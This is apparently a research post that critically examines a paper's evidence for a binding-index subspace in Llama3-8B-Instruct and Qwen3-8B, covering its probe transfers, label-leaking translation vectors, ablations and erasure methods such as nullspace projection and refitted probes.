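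Suppose λ is one half. In the shuffled story, Portland has relation index 1 and position 3, while Dallas has relation index 3 and position 1, so the probe outputs 2 for both. It can't distinguish the city where Eric was born from the city he loves. Yet its R² on the relation index is 0.73, because its output still matches the relation index for facts that didn't move. Averaging that with a perfect R² on the entity index gives 0.87.

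With an average of 0.8, λ could be as large as 0.61. At that value the probe would read about 1.8 at Dallas and 2.2 at Portland, which puts the two cities in the wrong order. The reported score alone is therefore compatible with a subspace that follows position more than relation.

The pattern of scores makes such a large λ unlikely. If position were the main source of error, the transfer from original to shuffled stories would be clearly the worst of the four. With λ at 0.61, the transfer from original to ablated stories would average 0.96, but Dai and colleagues report about 0.8 for all four. That suggests a source of error that affects every transfer, and the new wording is an obvious candidate. If wording lowered the probe's accuracy in all four, position would explain less of the error in the transfer from original to shuffled stories.

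Some mixing would still be unsurprising, since models also combine position with other cues when they answer questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this consistently in nine models and ten binding tasks, and their formula for how the cues combine predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

Another difficulty is that the projection may have been fitted to some of the activations it is tested on. In the printed example, all three versions open with the same sentences about Ross, the first entity, so the activations for those sentences are identical. If the edited stories come from the same tables as the originals, as they do in this example, fitting the projection to the originals already used the activations of Ross's four cities with their correct labels. Those cities make up a third of the attributes in a shuffled story and half of those in an ablated one.

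Average scores can hide a large loss. In the transfer from original to ablated stories, the average of 0.8 could combine 1.0 for the entity index with 0.6 for the relation index. In that case, if the probe made no errors on Ross, all the error would fall on the four edited attributes, and the relation R² on those alone would be about 0.05. This is the worst case, but it is consistent with the published average.

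Scoring the relation index separately, and only for the second and third entities, would remove most of this ambiguity without new stories. On the shuffled versions, a fact counter fitted to the originals would then score −0.6, an even mixture 0.6, and a probe that followed the relation perfectly 1.

### Interrupted lists

Dai and colleagues also varied the distance between facts about the same entity. In the original stories, each entity's four facts appear consecutively. The new stories give one, two or three facts about each entity, then return to each entity for the rest.

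One such story first states where a window, a glass and a keyboard were made. It then names the countries that designed, imported and banned the window, and does the same for the glass and the keyboard. The indices stay the same because the story still introduces the relations in the same order, starting with making.

Dai and colleagues could still predict the indices easily when they fitted new projections to these stories. They also transferred projections between the original and interrupted versions, and they describe the performance as largely stable. They conclude that the subspace is robust to the distance between mentions.

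The transfers are more informative than that because they rule out two kinds of counting. The table gives the average R² expected from a projection fitted to the original stories, under the same assumptions as before. The columns show how many facts each entity gets before the interruption.

| What the projection follows | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the whole story | −0.43 | −0.03 | −0.43 |
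| Facts since the entity's name last appeared | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All facts so far about the entity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The relation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the probe has memorised the label for each of the twelve places in the original stories, and the interruption moves most attributes to a different place. In the second, the probe identifies the entity correctly but restarts its count whenever the story returns to that entity. If the story returns to the window after giving two facts about it, this probe would read the window's export destination as 1 instead of 3. These scores are too low to be called largely stable, so the projection cannot mainly follow either a running count or a restarting count.

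The last two rows are identical. A model that kept a count of the facts about the window, and resumed the count after an interruption, would pass these tests without encoding any relation. Only reordering or omitting facts can distinguish this count from the relation.

### Thirteen patterns

Dai and colleagues made another set of stories by omitting facts. They worried that the grid might be an artefact of giving every entity the same four relations, so they wrote 13 patterns in which entities have different relations. (Two of the patterns are identical as printed.) They made 1,000 stories for each pattern and report results for the city and country categories.

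The simplest patterns have four attributes. In pattern 1, the story gives Lee's birthplace, Rick's home, and the cities that Ian loves and dislikes, so no relation appears twice. Pattern 6 has six attributes: Lee's birthplace and home, the cities that Rick loves and dislikes, and Ian's birthplace and the city he dislikes. The later patterns have eight to ten attributes, and their entities share more relations.

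A projection fitted to each pattern reached an R² of about 0.95 in both models. This seems like strong evidence because position no longer equals relation index. In pattern 6, for example, the city that Rick loves comes first among his facts but has index 3.

But position and relation index are still closely correlated. Every pattern lists an entity's relations in ascending order, so a later position nearly always means a higher index. In pattern 8, the entities have relations 1 and 2, relations 1, 3 and 4, and relations 1, 2 and 4. The first fact always has index 1, the second has 2 or 3, and the third has 4. A linear fit from position to relation index has an R² of 0.94.

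A linear probe can also predict the relation index partly from the entity index, since later relations often first appear with later entities. A probe with only the position and the entity index would score at least 0.85 on the relation index in every pattern except the sixth. If it scored perfectly on the entity index, its average across the two indices would be at least 0.93 in those patterns. In pattern 6, it would score 0.54 on the relation index and average 0.77 if the entity index were a single number. The average would rise to 0.93 if the activations held a separate tag for each entity. A score of around 0.95 within each pattern is therefore about what a fact counter could achieve.

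Transfer between patterns is a harder test. Dai and colleagues report that a projection fitted to one pattern generally predicts the indices well in another. The exceptions were projections fitted to complex patterns such as pattern 13, which did poorly on patterns 1 to 3, and projections fitted to patterns 1 to 3, which did poorly on patterns 8 to 13.

For the first exception, they looked at the relation index alone and found that the projection from pattern 13 again performed strongly. This may be the best evidence against position in the experiments, because a probe could hardly do well on patterns 1 to 3 by counting facts about each entity. In those patterns, most attributes are the first fact about their entity, whatever their relation. In pattern 1, for example, Rick's home and the city that Ian loves both come first, but their relation indices are 2 and 3. A probe that only counted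 facts, fitted to pattern 13, would predict about 1 for both. Its R² on the relation index would be −0.6 in pattern 1, −1.0 in pattern 2 and −1.5 in pattern 3.

So the failure lies in the entity index. Dai and colleagues say this happens because each relation occurs only once in patterns 1 to 3, so the relation index alone identifies the attribute and the entity index is redundant.

Redundancy is a good explanation for the second exception. If the entity index and relation index rise together in the stories used for fitting, a regression can predict both from one direction, but that direction will fail to predict both when the indices no longer rise together. Dai and colleagues found that a single component was enough to fit patterns 1 to 4.

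It explains the first exception less well. Here the projection comes from pattern 13, where the two indices differ, so it should recover the entity index in pattern 1 if the model encodes it there in the same form. Redundancy can't be the reason the model left the index out, because when the model reaches Rick's first city, it has no information about whether the story will mention a second one.

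The text before that city has changed. Three attributes come before Rick's first city in pattern 13 and six before Ian's, compared with one and two in pattern 1. If the entity direction partly reflects how much text or how many facts came before, a projection from pattern 13 would place Rick and Ian too early. The results for interrupted lists are evidence against the direction reflecting only the amount of preceding text or facts, but not against a partial influence. Adding filler sentences before Rick and Ian in pattern 1 would test for one, much as Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) did with their boxes.

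### Index and meaning move together

No relation type changes its index within a category in any of these tests. In the city stories, "was born in" always has index 1 and "lives in" always has index 2. This holds for the original stories, both edits, the interrupted lists and all 13 patterns. Even when a pattern spreads the relations over three people, birthplace comes first, then home, loved city and disliked city.

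A probe could therefore still predict every relation index correctly from meaning alone. In the shuffled story, it would predict 3 at Dallas because the sentence is about fondness, without using the fact that the city Ross loves came third.

Even an ordered grid is compatible with this. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts about entities. The first layer stores each fact's address as roughly the sum of an entity part and a relation part, and the second layer finds the answer by matching that address. If Llama3-8B-Instruct stored a similar sum, with a fixed vector for each relation's meaning, PLS could arrange the attributes in the same grid.

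A code based on what relations mean and a code based on the order in which a story introduces them would both be relational. The results from the edited stories, the interrupted lists and the transfers from pattern 13 all favour a relational code over counting, but they don't support the more specific claim that the model numbers relations as a story introduces them. Attributes with similar relations tend to lie close together in the CBR subspace, which is some evidence that the code reflects meaning.

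Dai and colleagues let the link between a relation and its index vary only in Re-DocRED, the collection of real documents. They numbered the relations in each document in order of first appearance, so the same relation could have different indices in different documents.

Both readings predict the higher scores on documents that resemble the training set. The paper's example is the opening of a politician's biography, which gives his date of birth, nationality, party and legislature in that order. Other politicians' biographies probably start similarly. A probe that recognised dates of birth and parties could then predict the index in similar documents, but would fail in documents with a different subject or order.

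### Rotating the order of introduction

The simplest way to separate index from meaning is to rotate the order in which the first person's facts appear.

| First person's facts, in order | Birthplace | Home | Loved city | Disliked city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace, home, loved, disliked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| home, loved, disliked, birthplace | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| loved, disliked, birthplace, home | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
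| disliked, birthplace, home, loved | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Each relation occurs once with each index. The stories should put the second and third people's facts in random order, because counting facts would otherwise give the right index every time. Zhou uses a related design for questions, reversing the facts in a list to separate order from content, but the CBR stories need the reordering at the level of relation types.

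A researcher could then fit a projection to three of the four sets and test it on the fourth, scoring only the second and third people. R² on the relation index should be close to 1 if the activations encode the order of introduction, and about 0 if they encode only within-entity position, which is unrelated to the index for those two people.

A probe that relied only on the meaning of each relation would get a negative score. The birthplace has indices 1, 4 and 3 in the first three sets, so the probe would learn to predict their average, 2.67, for birthplaces. The correct index in the fourth set is 2. The probe would also predict 2 for the loved city, where the correct index is 4, and 3 for the disliked city, where it is 1. Any relation with a high index in the fourth set must have had low ones in the other three, so the predictions fall as the correct index rises, and R² is −0.78.

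The existing projections would also give a clear result without refitting. If the projection from the original stories follows meaning, it will still output 1 at every birthplace, and its R² on the relation index will be −1.4 in the second and fourth sets and −2.2 in the third. If it follows the order of introduction, it should score about as well on these sets as on the shuffled stories.

Rotation still leaves some regularities in the first person's facts. For example, the home comes right after the birthplace in three of the four sets, so a probe could detect which relation precedes an attribute instead of the attribute's index. Using all 24 orders would remove that link, and 1,000 stories per category would allow about 40 in each order.

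## Comparing countries, cities, jobs, objects and people

Testing a projection on stories about different subjects is another way to distinguish an index from the meaning of a relation. If a projection fitted to stories about people and cities works by detecting "was born in", it should fail on stories about products and countries, which don't contain that relation. A projection that uses an abstract index should work on both, because birthplaces come first in the stories about people and places of manufacture come first in the stories about products.

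The test is weaker because some relations with the same index in the stories by Dai and colleagues also have similar meanings. In three categories, the first relation is an origin (manufacture, birth or creation). For countries, cities and jobs, the last relation is negative (a ban, a disliked city or a disliked job), so a projection could carry over between those three partly because it captures negative meaning. Similar meanings would help less between cities and objects, because the loved city has index 3 and the favourite object has index 4.

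A fact's position among the facts about its entity is a bigger problem. In stories that keep to table order, that position equals the relation index in every category, so a probe that only counted facts could transfer perfectly between categories. Comparing categories can therefore provide evidence against a code for particular meanings, but not against counting.

### Using one category's projection on another

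Dai and colleagues fitted a 15-component projection to each category and used it to predict the indices in the others. In a short version of the paper from March 2026, they report an R² typically between 0.45 and 0.8 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, which they call moderate generality.

The full paper compares two hypotheses. The first is that all categories share a single subspace, so one projection can read the indices in every category. The second is that each category has its own version of the subspace, and that adding a suitable vector, called a translation vector, to the activations from one category aligns them with those from another. The paper treats a single shared subspace as less likely because the scores varied between categories.

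A combined R² does little to distinguish between these hypotheses, because quite different failures produce similar scores. The combined R² in the table is assumed to be a plain average of the two indices.

| What the projection outputs in the new category | Entity index | Relation index | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right entity index, and 2.5 for every relation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Both indices, each half a step too high | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
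| Both indices, with half the correct spread around their means | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Nothing about the relation has carried over in the first row, while everything except a constant error has in the second. A constant error of between 0.4 and 0.7 of a step on both indices would produce scores from 0.8 down to 0.45, so scores in this range are compatible with a shared subspace whose starting point differs between categories.

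An average of 0.8, the top of the range, requires at least 0.6 on the relation index, so something about that index must carry over between at least some categories. Counting would carry over, and so might the similar meanings of some relations, but a code made up of unrelated meanings would not. An average of 0.5 or below is possible even if the relation index does not carry over at all.

Dai and colleagues could run a stricter test with the stories they already have. They could fit a projection to the original stories about objects and score its relation index on the shuffled stories about cities. The projection would pass if it captured an abstract index. It would fail if it only captured each fact's position, because shuffling moves the facts, and the relations' meanings would be little help because the two sets of stories use different relations.

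### Direction and offset

A projection can fail in a new category because the index directions have turned or because all the activations have moved. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a formal account of turning, using a probe that separates squares from circles. Take the vector from the average circle to the average square, once for red shapes and once for blue ones, and let α be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the probe lies along the red vector, it separates blue squares from blue circles by

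α × (distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle)

When α is 1, the probe separates blue shapes as well as the distance between them allows. When α is 0, the shapes' averages are the same along the probe's direction, and when α is negative, the probe puts the shapes in the wrong order. Adding the same vector to every blue activation doesn't change α, but it shifts all the probe's outputs for those activations, which can greatly reduce R².

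This makes the two hypotheses more similar than they seem. If one translation vector per category restores the scores, the index directions were already the same across categories, and their subspaces differ only by an offset. If restoring the scores takes a separate vector for each index pair, the directions may be unrelated.

### A correction that contains the answer

Dai and colleagues computed a separate vector for each index pair. Let h₁(e, r) stand for activations with label [e, r] in the category used to fit the projection, and h₂(e, r) for those in the new category. The translation vector is

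Δ(e, r) = mean of h₁(e, r) − mean of h₂(e, r)

Three entities and four relations give twelve vectors for each pair of categories. Dai and colleagues added the matching vector to each activation from the new category before applying the projection. R² improved in both models, which the researchers took as support for the translation hypothesis.

But choosing the matching vector requires the label, which is what the projection is supposed to predict. A toy case with two entities and two relations shows how much this matters. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. In the city stories, these are the two indices in the label, so a city with label [2, 1] has the activation (2, 1), and the projection returns the numbers unchanged. In the country stories, suppose every activation is (5, 5) whatever the label, so it contains no index information.

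For countries with label [2, 1], the translation vector is (2, 1) − (5, 5) = (−3, −4). Adding it to (5, 5) gives (2, 1), and the projection outputs the correct label. The same happens for the other three labels, so R² is 1, but all the information came from the choice of vector.

The general case works the same way. Adding Δ(e, r) to an activation h₂ gives

mean of h₁(e, r) + (h₂ − mean of h₂(e, r))

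The corrected activations for each label have the same average as in the original category, regardless of where they started. Only their scatter around that average still comes from the new category. If the projection originally gave a × index + constant for the new category, the translation vectors supply the missing (1 − a) × index, which is none of the index when a is 1 and all of it when a is 0.

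### What the published checks can detect

Dai and colleagues found that the translation vector did better than a random vector, a vector with the right length and a random direction, and one with the right direction and a random length. It also did better than a matrix they fitted to turn activations from one category into activations from another.

The random directions don't test for leaked labels, because they destroy the useful shift between categories along with any label information. The matrix is a fairer comparison, since it applies the same operation to every attribute and doesn't require the label. Its lower score is what we would expect if labels leaked, but the matrix has almost 17 million entries, so overfitting could also explain the result.

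They also tested whether the vectors contain index information by applying the projection to the translation vector alone. For some pairs of categories, the vector predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activations did, and they accept that it may contain such information. For others, such as objects to cities and jobs to cities, it predicted them less well. They conclude that the results only partly support leakage as an explanation.

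A low score for the vector alone is weak evidence against leakage, because a constant error also lowers R². The table extends the toy case to show this. In its right-hand column, the country activations contain both indices, but each number is 3.5 too high.

| Correction to the country activations | R² if they contain no index information | R² if they contain both indices, shifted by 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
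| None | −49 | −48 |
| One vector for each index pair | 1 | 1 |
| The same, after shuffling the country labels | 1 | 0 |
| Translation vector alone, without the activation | −99 | −100 |
| One vector for the whole category | 0 | 1 |

In the left-hand column, the vector alone scores worse than the uncorrected activations, although the vector contains the whole label and the activations contain none of it.

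Shuffling the country labels before computing the vectors would reveal the leak. If the country activations contain no index information, each shuffled label still gets a vector that moves its activations to the right place, and R² stays at 1. If they do contain the indices, the real indices interfere with the shuffled ones, and R² drops to 0. Dai and colleagues don't shuffle the labels this way in any of their checks.

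### One shift for each category

The last row of the table needs no labels. It replaces each activation h₂ with

h₂ − m₂ + m₁

where m₂ is the average of all the activations in the new category and m₁ is the average in the original one. Every story contains each index pair once, so neither average favours any index.

*Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) applies the same idea to medical imaging. It shifts the labelled image features from one hospital so that their average matches that of unlabelled images from another, then trains a probe on the shifted features.

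The explanation that Dai and colleagues offer for their translation vectors requires only a shift like this. They treat an activation as the sum of an index part and a category part:

h = f_index v_index + f_category v_category

Each v is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature. The directions can overlap, so a projection fitted to one category also picks up some of the category part. That part changes in a new category, which makes the output wrong. Adding the difference between the two category parts corrects it. This difference is the same for all twelve index pairs, so if the explanation is right, one shared shift should work as well as a separate shift for each pair. Any gap between the two scores would suggest that the index part also differs between categories and that the twelve separate shifts were correcting for this.

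In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a test like this on the image model DINOv3. They drew scenes with the same layout in two visual styles and trained a probe on each style to read the positions of people and animals from the model's activations. They subtracted each style's average from its activations and tested each probe on the other style. The correlation between predicted and real positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. In an untrained copy of the network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23.

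Even when the averages matched, R² across styles could be as low as −58.8, because the activations also had a different scale. Kutluozen and colleagues then used half of the images in the new style to rescale the probe's output. This raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained network. Reporting correlations for the CBR transfers would similarly show whether the index was lost or just had the wrong offset or scale. Kutluozen and colleagues treat successful transfer as necessary for the kind of representation they were looking for, but not as proof of it.

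A vector can depend on the label without being a leak. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether binding vectors from one task work in another, using texts about three people and their countries. They subtracted the differences between the binding tags, which reduced LLaMA-30B's accuracy to about chance, and then added the corresponding differences from another task. Accuracy rose to 71% with vectors from texts about coloured shapes and 80% with vectors from texts about fruit, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors. It rose to only 47% with vectors from a task whose attributes were several tokens long.

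Adding a different random vector for each person would also distinguish the three people, and a newly fitted probe could learn to tell those vectors apart. But with random vectors, the model was right only 31% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The model itself had to use the vectors to answer, so choosing them by label could not produce the right answer on its own. This is good evidence that tasks share something like an entity index, but the texts had only one relation, so they can't show whether tasks also share a relation index. Zhou likewise finds that vectors for order of mention carry over between six relations.

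### Relations with similar meanings

Dai and colleagues also asked whether the CBR subspace encodes meaning. They wrote stories in which some of the four relations mean nearly the same thing, using three patterns of similarity. Some of their examples are about jobs.

| Pattern | What the story says about Bob, in order |
|---|---|
| 2to2 | works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard, dislikes being a student |
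| 1to3 | is a coach, feels frustrated about being an editor, hates the idea of being a guard, finds no joy in being a student |
| 3to1 | works as a coach, serves as an editor, takes on the role of a guard, dislikes being a student |

They applied the four-component projection from the main stories and measured the cosine similarity between the projected attributes. Attributes with similar relations formed blocks of high similarity that matched the intended pattern. In 1to3, for example, editor, guard and student were close together. The blocks also appeared in stories about cities and countries, and in both models.

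The 2to2 pattern, the only one in the short version of the paper, is weak evidence by itself. PLS subtracts the average before projecting, so indices 1 and 2 lie on one side of zero and indices 3 and 4 on the other. An evenly spaced index would put attributes 1 and 2 in one block and 3 and 4 in another, whatever the relations meant. In the printed example, the blocks also match the sentence boundaries. The other two patterns are much more informative because neither the index nor the sentence boundaries would group three attributes together.

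As a control, Dai and colleagues projected the same activations onto the same number of random directions. The blocks were less clear, which they took as evidence that the CBR subspace carries the meaning. But similarities measured along only four random directions are very noisy. Two activations with a true cosine of 0 would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5 after projection. Averaging over many random projections, or measuring similarity in the full activations, would show whether meaning is concentrated in the CBR subspace or just easier to see there.

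The simplest explanation for the blocks is that the subspace contains some information about what the relations mean. The blocks are hard to explain if the subspace only counts facts or gives every relation its own arbitrary index. A count, for example, would run 1, 2, 3, 4 in all three patterns. Meaning and index always vary together in the main stories, so nothing in the PLS fit would exclude meaning. The subspace could still contain an index or a count as well, which would help explain why projections partly work in categories with different relations.

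Alternatively, the model might treat "hates being" and "dislikes being" as the same relation and give both the same index, which would also produce the blocks without recording what the relation means. The predicted indices would distinguish these explanations better than the similarities do. In the main job stories, the current job has index 1 and the disliked job has index 4, so the projection should give the following values for Bob's four jobs.

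| Pattern | A count of facts, or a separate index for each relation | One index shared by similar relations | Meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2to2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4, 4 |
| 1to3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3to1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 4 |

A mixture of meaning and counting would give values in between; in 1to3, an even mixture would give 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. Dai and colleagues report only the similarities, but they could compute the predicted indices from the same activations and their fitted regression.

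### Real documents

Re-DocRED is used to test the projection on text not written for the experiment. Tan, Xu and colleagues built the dataset in *Revisiting DocRED* (2022) from 4,053 Wikipedia documents labelled with 96 types of relation. It has 3,053 documents for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. Documents have about 19 entities on average, with about 28 triples each in the training set and 35 in the development set.

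The projection that Dai and colleagues fitted to the training set worked best on the development documents most similar to that set. They measured similarity with a model that turns texts into vectors, and compared 50 documents each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The result seems to be only weak evidence against an abstract index, which should depend less on a document's subject, because an unfamiliar subject could also shift all the activations, as the other categories may have done. Applying one label-free shift to each group would test this explanation.

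The labels are also less certain than in the stories. The original DocRED had 50,503 triples, and Tan and colleagues raised the total to 120,664 by adding missing facts. If annotators miss the first relation type in a document, every later type gets an index that is one too low. A name can also appear in several triples, as an entity in some and an attribute in others, whereas each attribute in the stories has exactly one index pair.

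An attribute's position in the document could also explain some of the score. Both indices follow the order of first appearance, so they tend to rise through a document. A projection that recorded only position could predict some of that rise, particularly in documents with similar openings. The baseline with shuffled indices can't rule this out, but a probe that used only the attribute's position would show how much of the score position can explain.

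## Deleting or disturbing the subspace inside the model

A probe reads activations without changing them. To find out whether Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B use the CBR subspace, Dai and colleagues altered the activations while the models answered questions about the stories.

Each question contained one worked example. In one story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, and the prompt ends "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to". The correct continuation is Berlin. The prompt doesn't include the name of the relation, so the model has to infer it from Sean's example.

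### Stretching the subspace

Let W be the matrix that projects a hidden state onto the CBR subspace, with one row for each direction. At the attribute tokens, Dai and colleagues replaced the activation h with

h* = h + α Wᵀ(W h)

W h gives the coordinates of h in the subspace, Wᵀ turns them back into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and α sets the strength of the disturbance. Their control took the same coordinates but wrote them along random directions, using a random matrix R:

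h* = h + α Rᵀ(W h)

In both models, increasing α lowered accuracy substantially along the CBR subspace but hardly changed it along the random directions. Dai and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models use the subspace to answer.

What the first formula does depends on α. Suppose the rows of W are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles. Then WWᵀ is the identity matrix, and

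W h* = W h + α WWᵀ(W h) = (1 + α) W h

The part of h outside the subspace stays the same. If the hidden state were (2, 3, 7) and the subspace were the first two coordinates, α = −1 would give (0, 0, 7) and α = 1 would give (4, 6, 7). The formula deletes the part of h inside the subspace only at α = −1. Any positive α stretches that part without removing information, because dividing its coordinates by 1 + α restores them. A new probe fitted to the stretched activations would predict the indices as well as before.

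The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the answers are sensitive to the values in the subspace, but not that the model needs them. Suppose a model stores two copies of the relation index, x and y, for each of one person's four attributes. When asked about relation q, it picks the attribute with the smallest value of

(x − q)² + (y − q)²

Setting x to 0 for every attribute adds the same amount, q², to each total, so the choice depends on y alone and is always right. Doubling x can make the choice wrong. For a question about relation 3, the correct attribute has x = 6 and y = 3, for a total of 9, while attribute 2 has x = 4 and y = 2, for a total of 2, so attribute 2 is chosen instead.

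| Question about relation | Answer with both copies | Answer with x deleted | Answer with x doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

This model doesn't need x at all, yet stretching x cuts its accuracy from 100% to 25%.

Two details make the CBR result harder to interpret. The formula doesn't subtract the average from h, so part of the disturbance may push all the attributes the same way, whatever their indices. Dai and colleagues also don't state whether W has orthonormal rows. If it doesn't, the formula stretches some directions more than others, and even α = −1 may not delete the subspace exactly.

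### Removing attention heads

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues removed attention heads from the model, the units within each layer that carry information from one token to another.

To choose the heads, Dai and colleagues paired each prompt with one in which the cities had traded places. In the original story, Perm is Sean's home, so the example indicates that the model should give Jose's home. In the altered story, Perm is Sean's birthplace, so the same example indicates that the model should give Jose's birthplace. The answer is Berlin both times, but the index pair needed at the final token changes from [2, 2] to [2, 1]. They copied the output of one head at a time from the altered prompt into the original and measured the relative change in the logit (the model's raw score) for Berlin. They used 300 prompts per category.

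A small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had the largest effects. Dai and colleagues then removed heads in order of their scores, replacing each head's output with its average. Accuracy in both models fell much more than when they removed random heads.

Some of that fall is expected because the researchers chose these heads for their influence on answers to the same kind of question. The experiment also tests the heads that feed the final token, which can carry many things besides the CBR coordinates. The paired prompts change the relation's meaning along with its index, so the experiment can't distinguish a head that carries index 2 from one that carries the meaning of "lives in".

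Random heads can be an unreliable control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) chose random heads to match the number of studied heads in each layer. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set gave 36.05% on the paper's measure, against a baseline of 4.05%. Eight more random sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the sets differed by only about one percentage point.

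### From one direction to a whole property

Setting α to −1 in the CBR experiment would delete the subspace, but not necessarily the indices. PLS finds a few directions that are enough to predict the labels, and other directions may carry the same information.

*Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) offers a remedy: delete the direction that best predicts the property, find the best direction in what remains, and repeat. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a version called iterative nullspace projection. It has three steps:

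1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which all its weighted sums are zero. With one weight vector, this means deleting one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that nullspace projection resembles partial least squares (PLS), since both find directions related to a label one after another. Nullspace projection removes those directions, whereas PLS keeps them.

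One test of a method for deleting a subspace used word vectors that carried gender associations. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the deletion and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A small neural network trained on the same cleaned vectors still reached 85.0%. The method removes information that a linear classifier can use, but information in other forms can survive.

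In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They erased grammatical properties and name types from the final hidden states of BERT, a language model with 768 numbers in each hidden state, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

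| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

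The clearest evidence that the model uses a property is for broad parts of speech, because erasing them lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did. The evidence for dependencies is much weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which severely damages the model whichever directions are removed. Phrase starts were easy to decode, but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

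Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased label back to the model and retrained the layers after the erasure. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information. A similar control for the CBR stories would delete the subspace and then restore the average coordinates for each attribute's index pair. If accuracy recovered, the damage would have come from losing something the index pair determines, rather than other information in the same directions.

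### Refitting the probe

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang argues that before interpreting a deletion, researchers should also train a new probe on the activations that remain. If the new probe still succeeds, the deletion didn't remove the property, and researchers can't tell from the change in the model's accuracy, however large or small, whether the model needed the property.

Jiang trained small models with four layers and 128 numbers in each hidden state. The tasks were to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even (Parity), the arrangement of three objects after a series of moves (S₃), and the nesting depth of brackets (Dyck). Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each of the 15 combinations of task and network was trained four times.

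Deleting the direction a probe had found left the information in place. On brackets, a refitted probe on the transformer scored 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. After one deletion, 58 of the 60 trained models had probe accuracy within 0.02 of the original. Accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used.

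Suppose the hidden state h = (y, y) stores the same yes-or-no value twice, and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's answers break down if the rest of the model reads the first number and stay the same if it reads the second, but the hidden state still contains y in both cases.

Jiang found both patterns. Deleting the probe's direction cost the transformer nearly a third of its accuracy on brackets, while the losses on Parity and S₃ were between 0 and 4.9% for every network. The small losses might suggest that the models didn't use the information, so Jiang repeated the test with iterative nullspace projection, removing up to 100 directions and scoring the damage as

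relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

In nine of the ten combinations for Parity and S₃, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98. For random subspaces with the same number of directions, the loss was at most 0.039. The table shows five of the ten combinations.

| Task and network | Refitted probe accuracy | Chance | Loss from erasure | Loss from random removal |
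|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S₃, transformer | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.968 | 0.039 |

The two Mamba-2 results are the best evidence that a model needed the information, since the erasure brought the probe almost to chance and the model failed. The LSTM result is weaker because the model failed even though a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. The LSTM needed the deleted directions, but Jiang's own check doesn't support the stronger claim that it needed parity to be linearly readable at that layer.

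Mamba on Parity is the exception among the ten, and its results varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions lowered the probe's score to 0.514, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Either the model used a form of the information that a linear probe can't read, or it got the answer without relying on that layer's linear code.

For brackets, the procedure reached the limit of 100 directions in every network. That is most of the 128-dimensional hidden state, and removing random subspaces of this size caused losses of 0.31 to 0.64. With only 32 directions, the transformer lost 0.83 from erasure and 0.04 from random removal, a much clearer difference.

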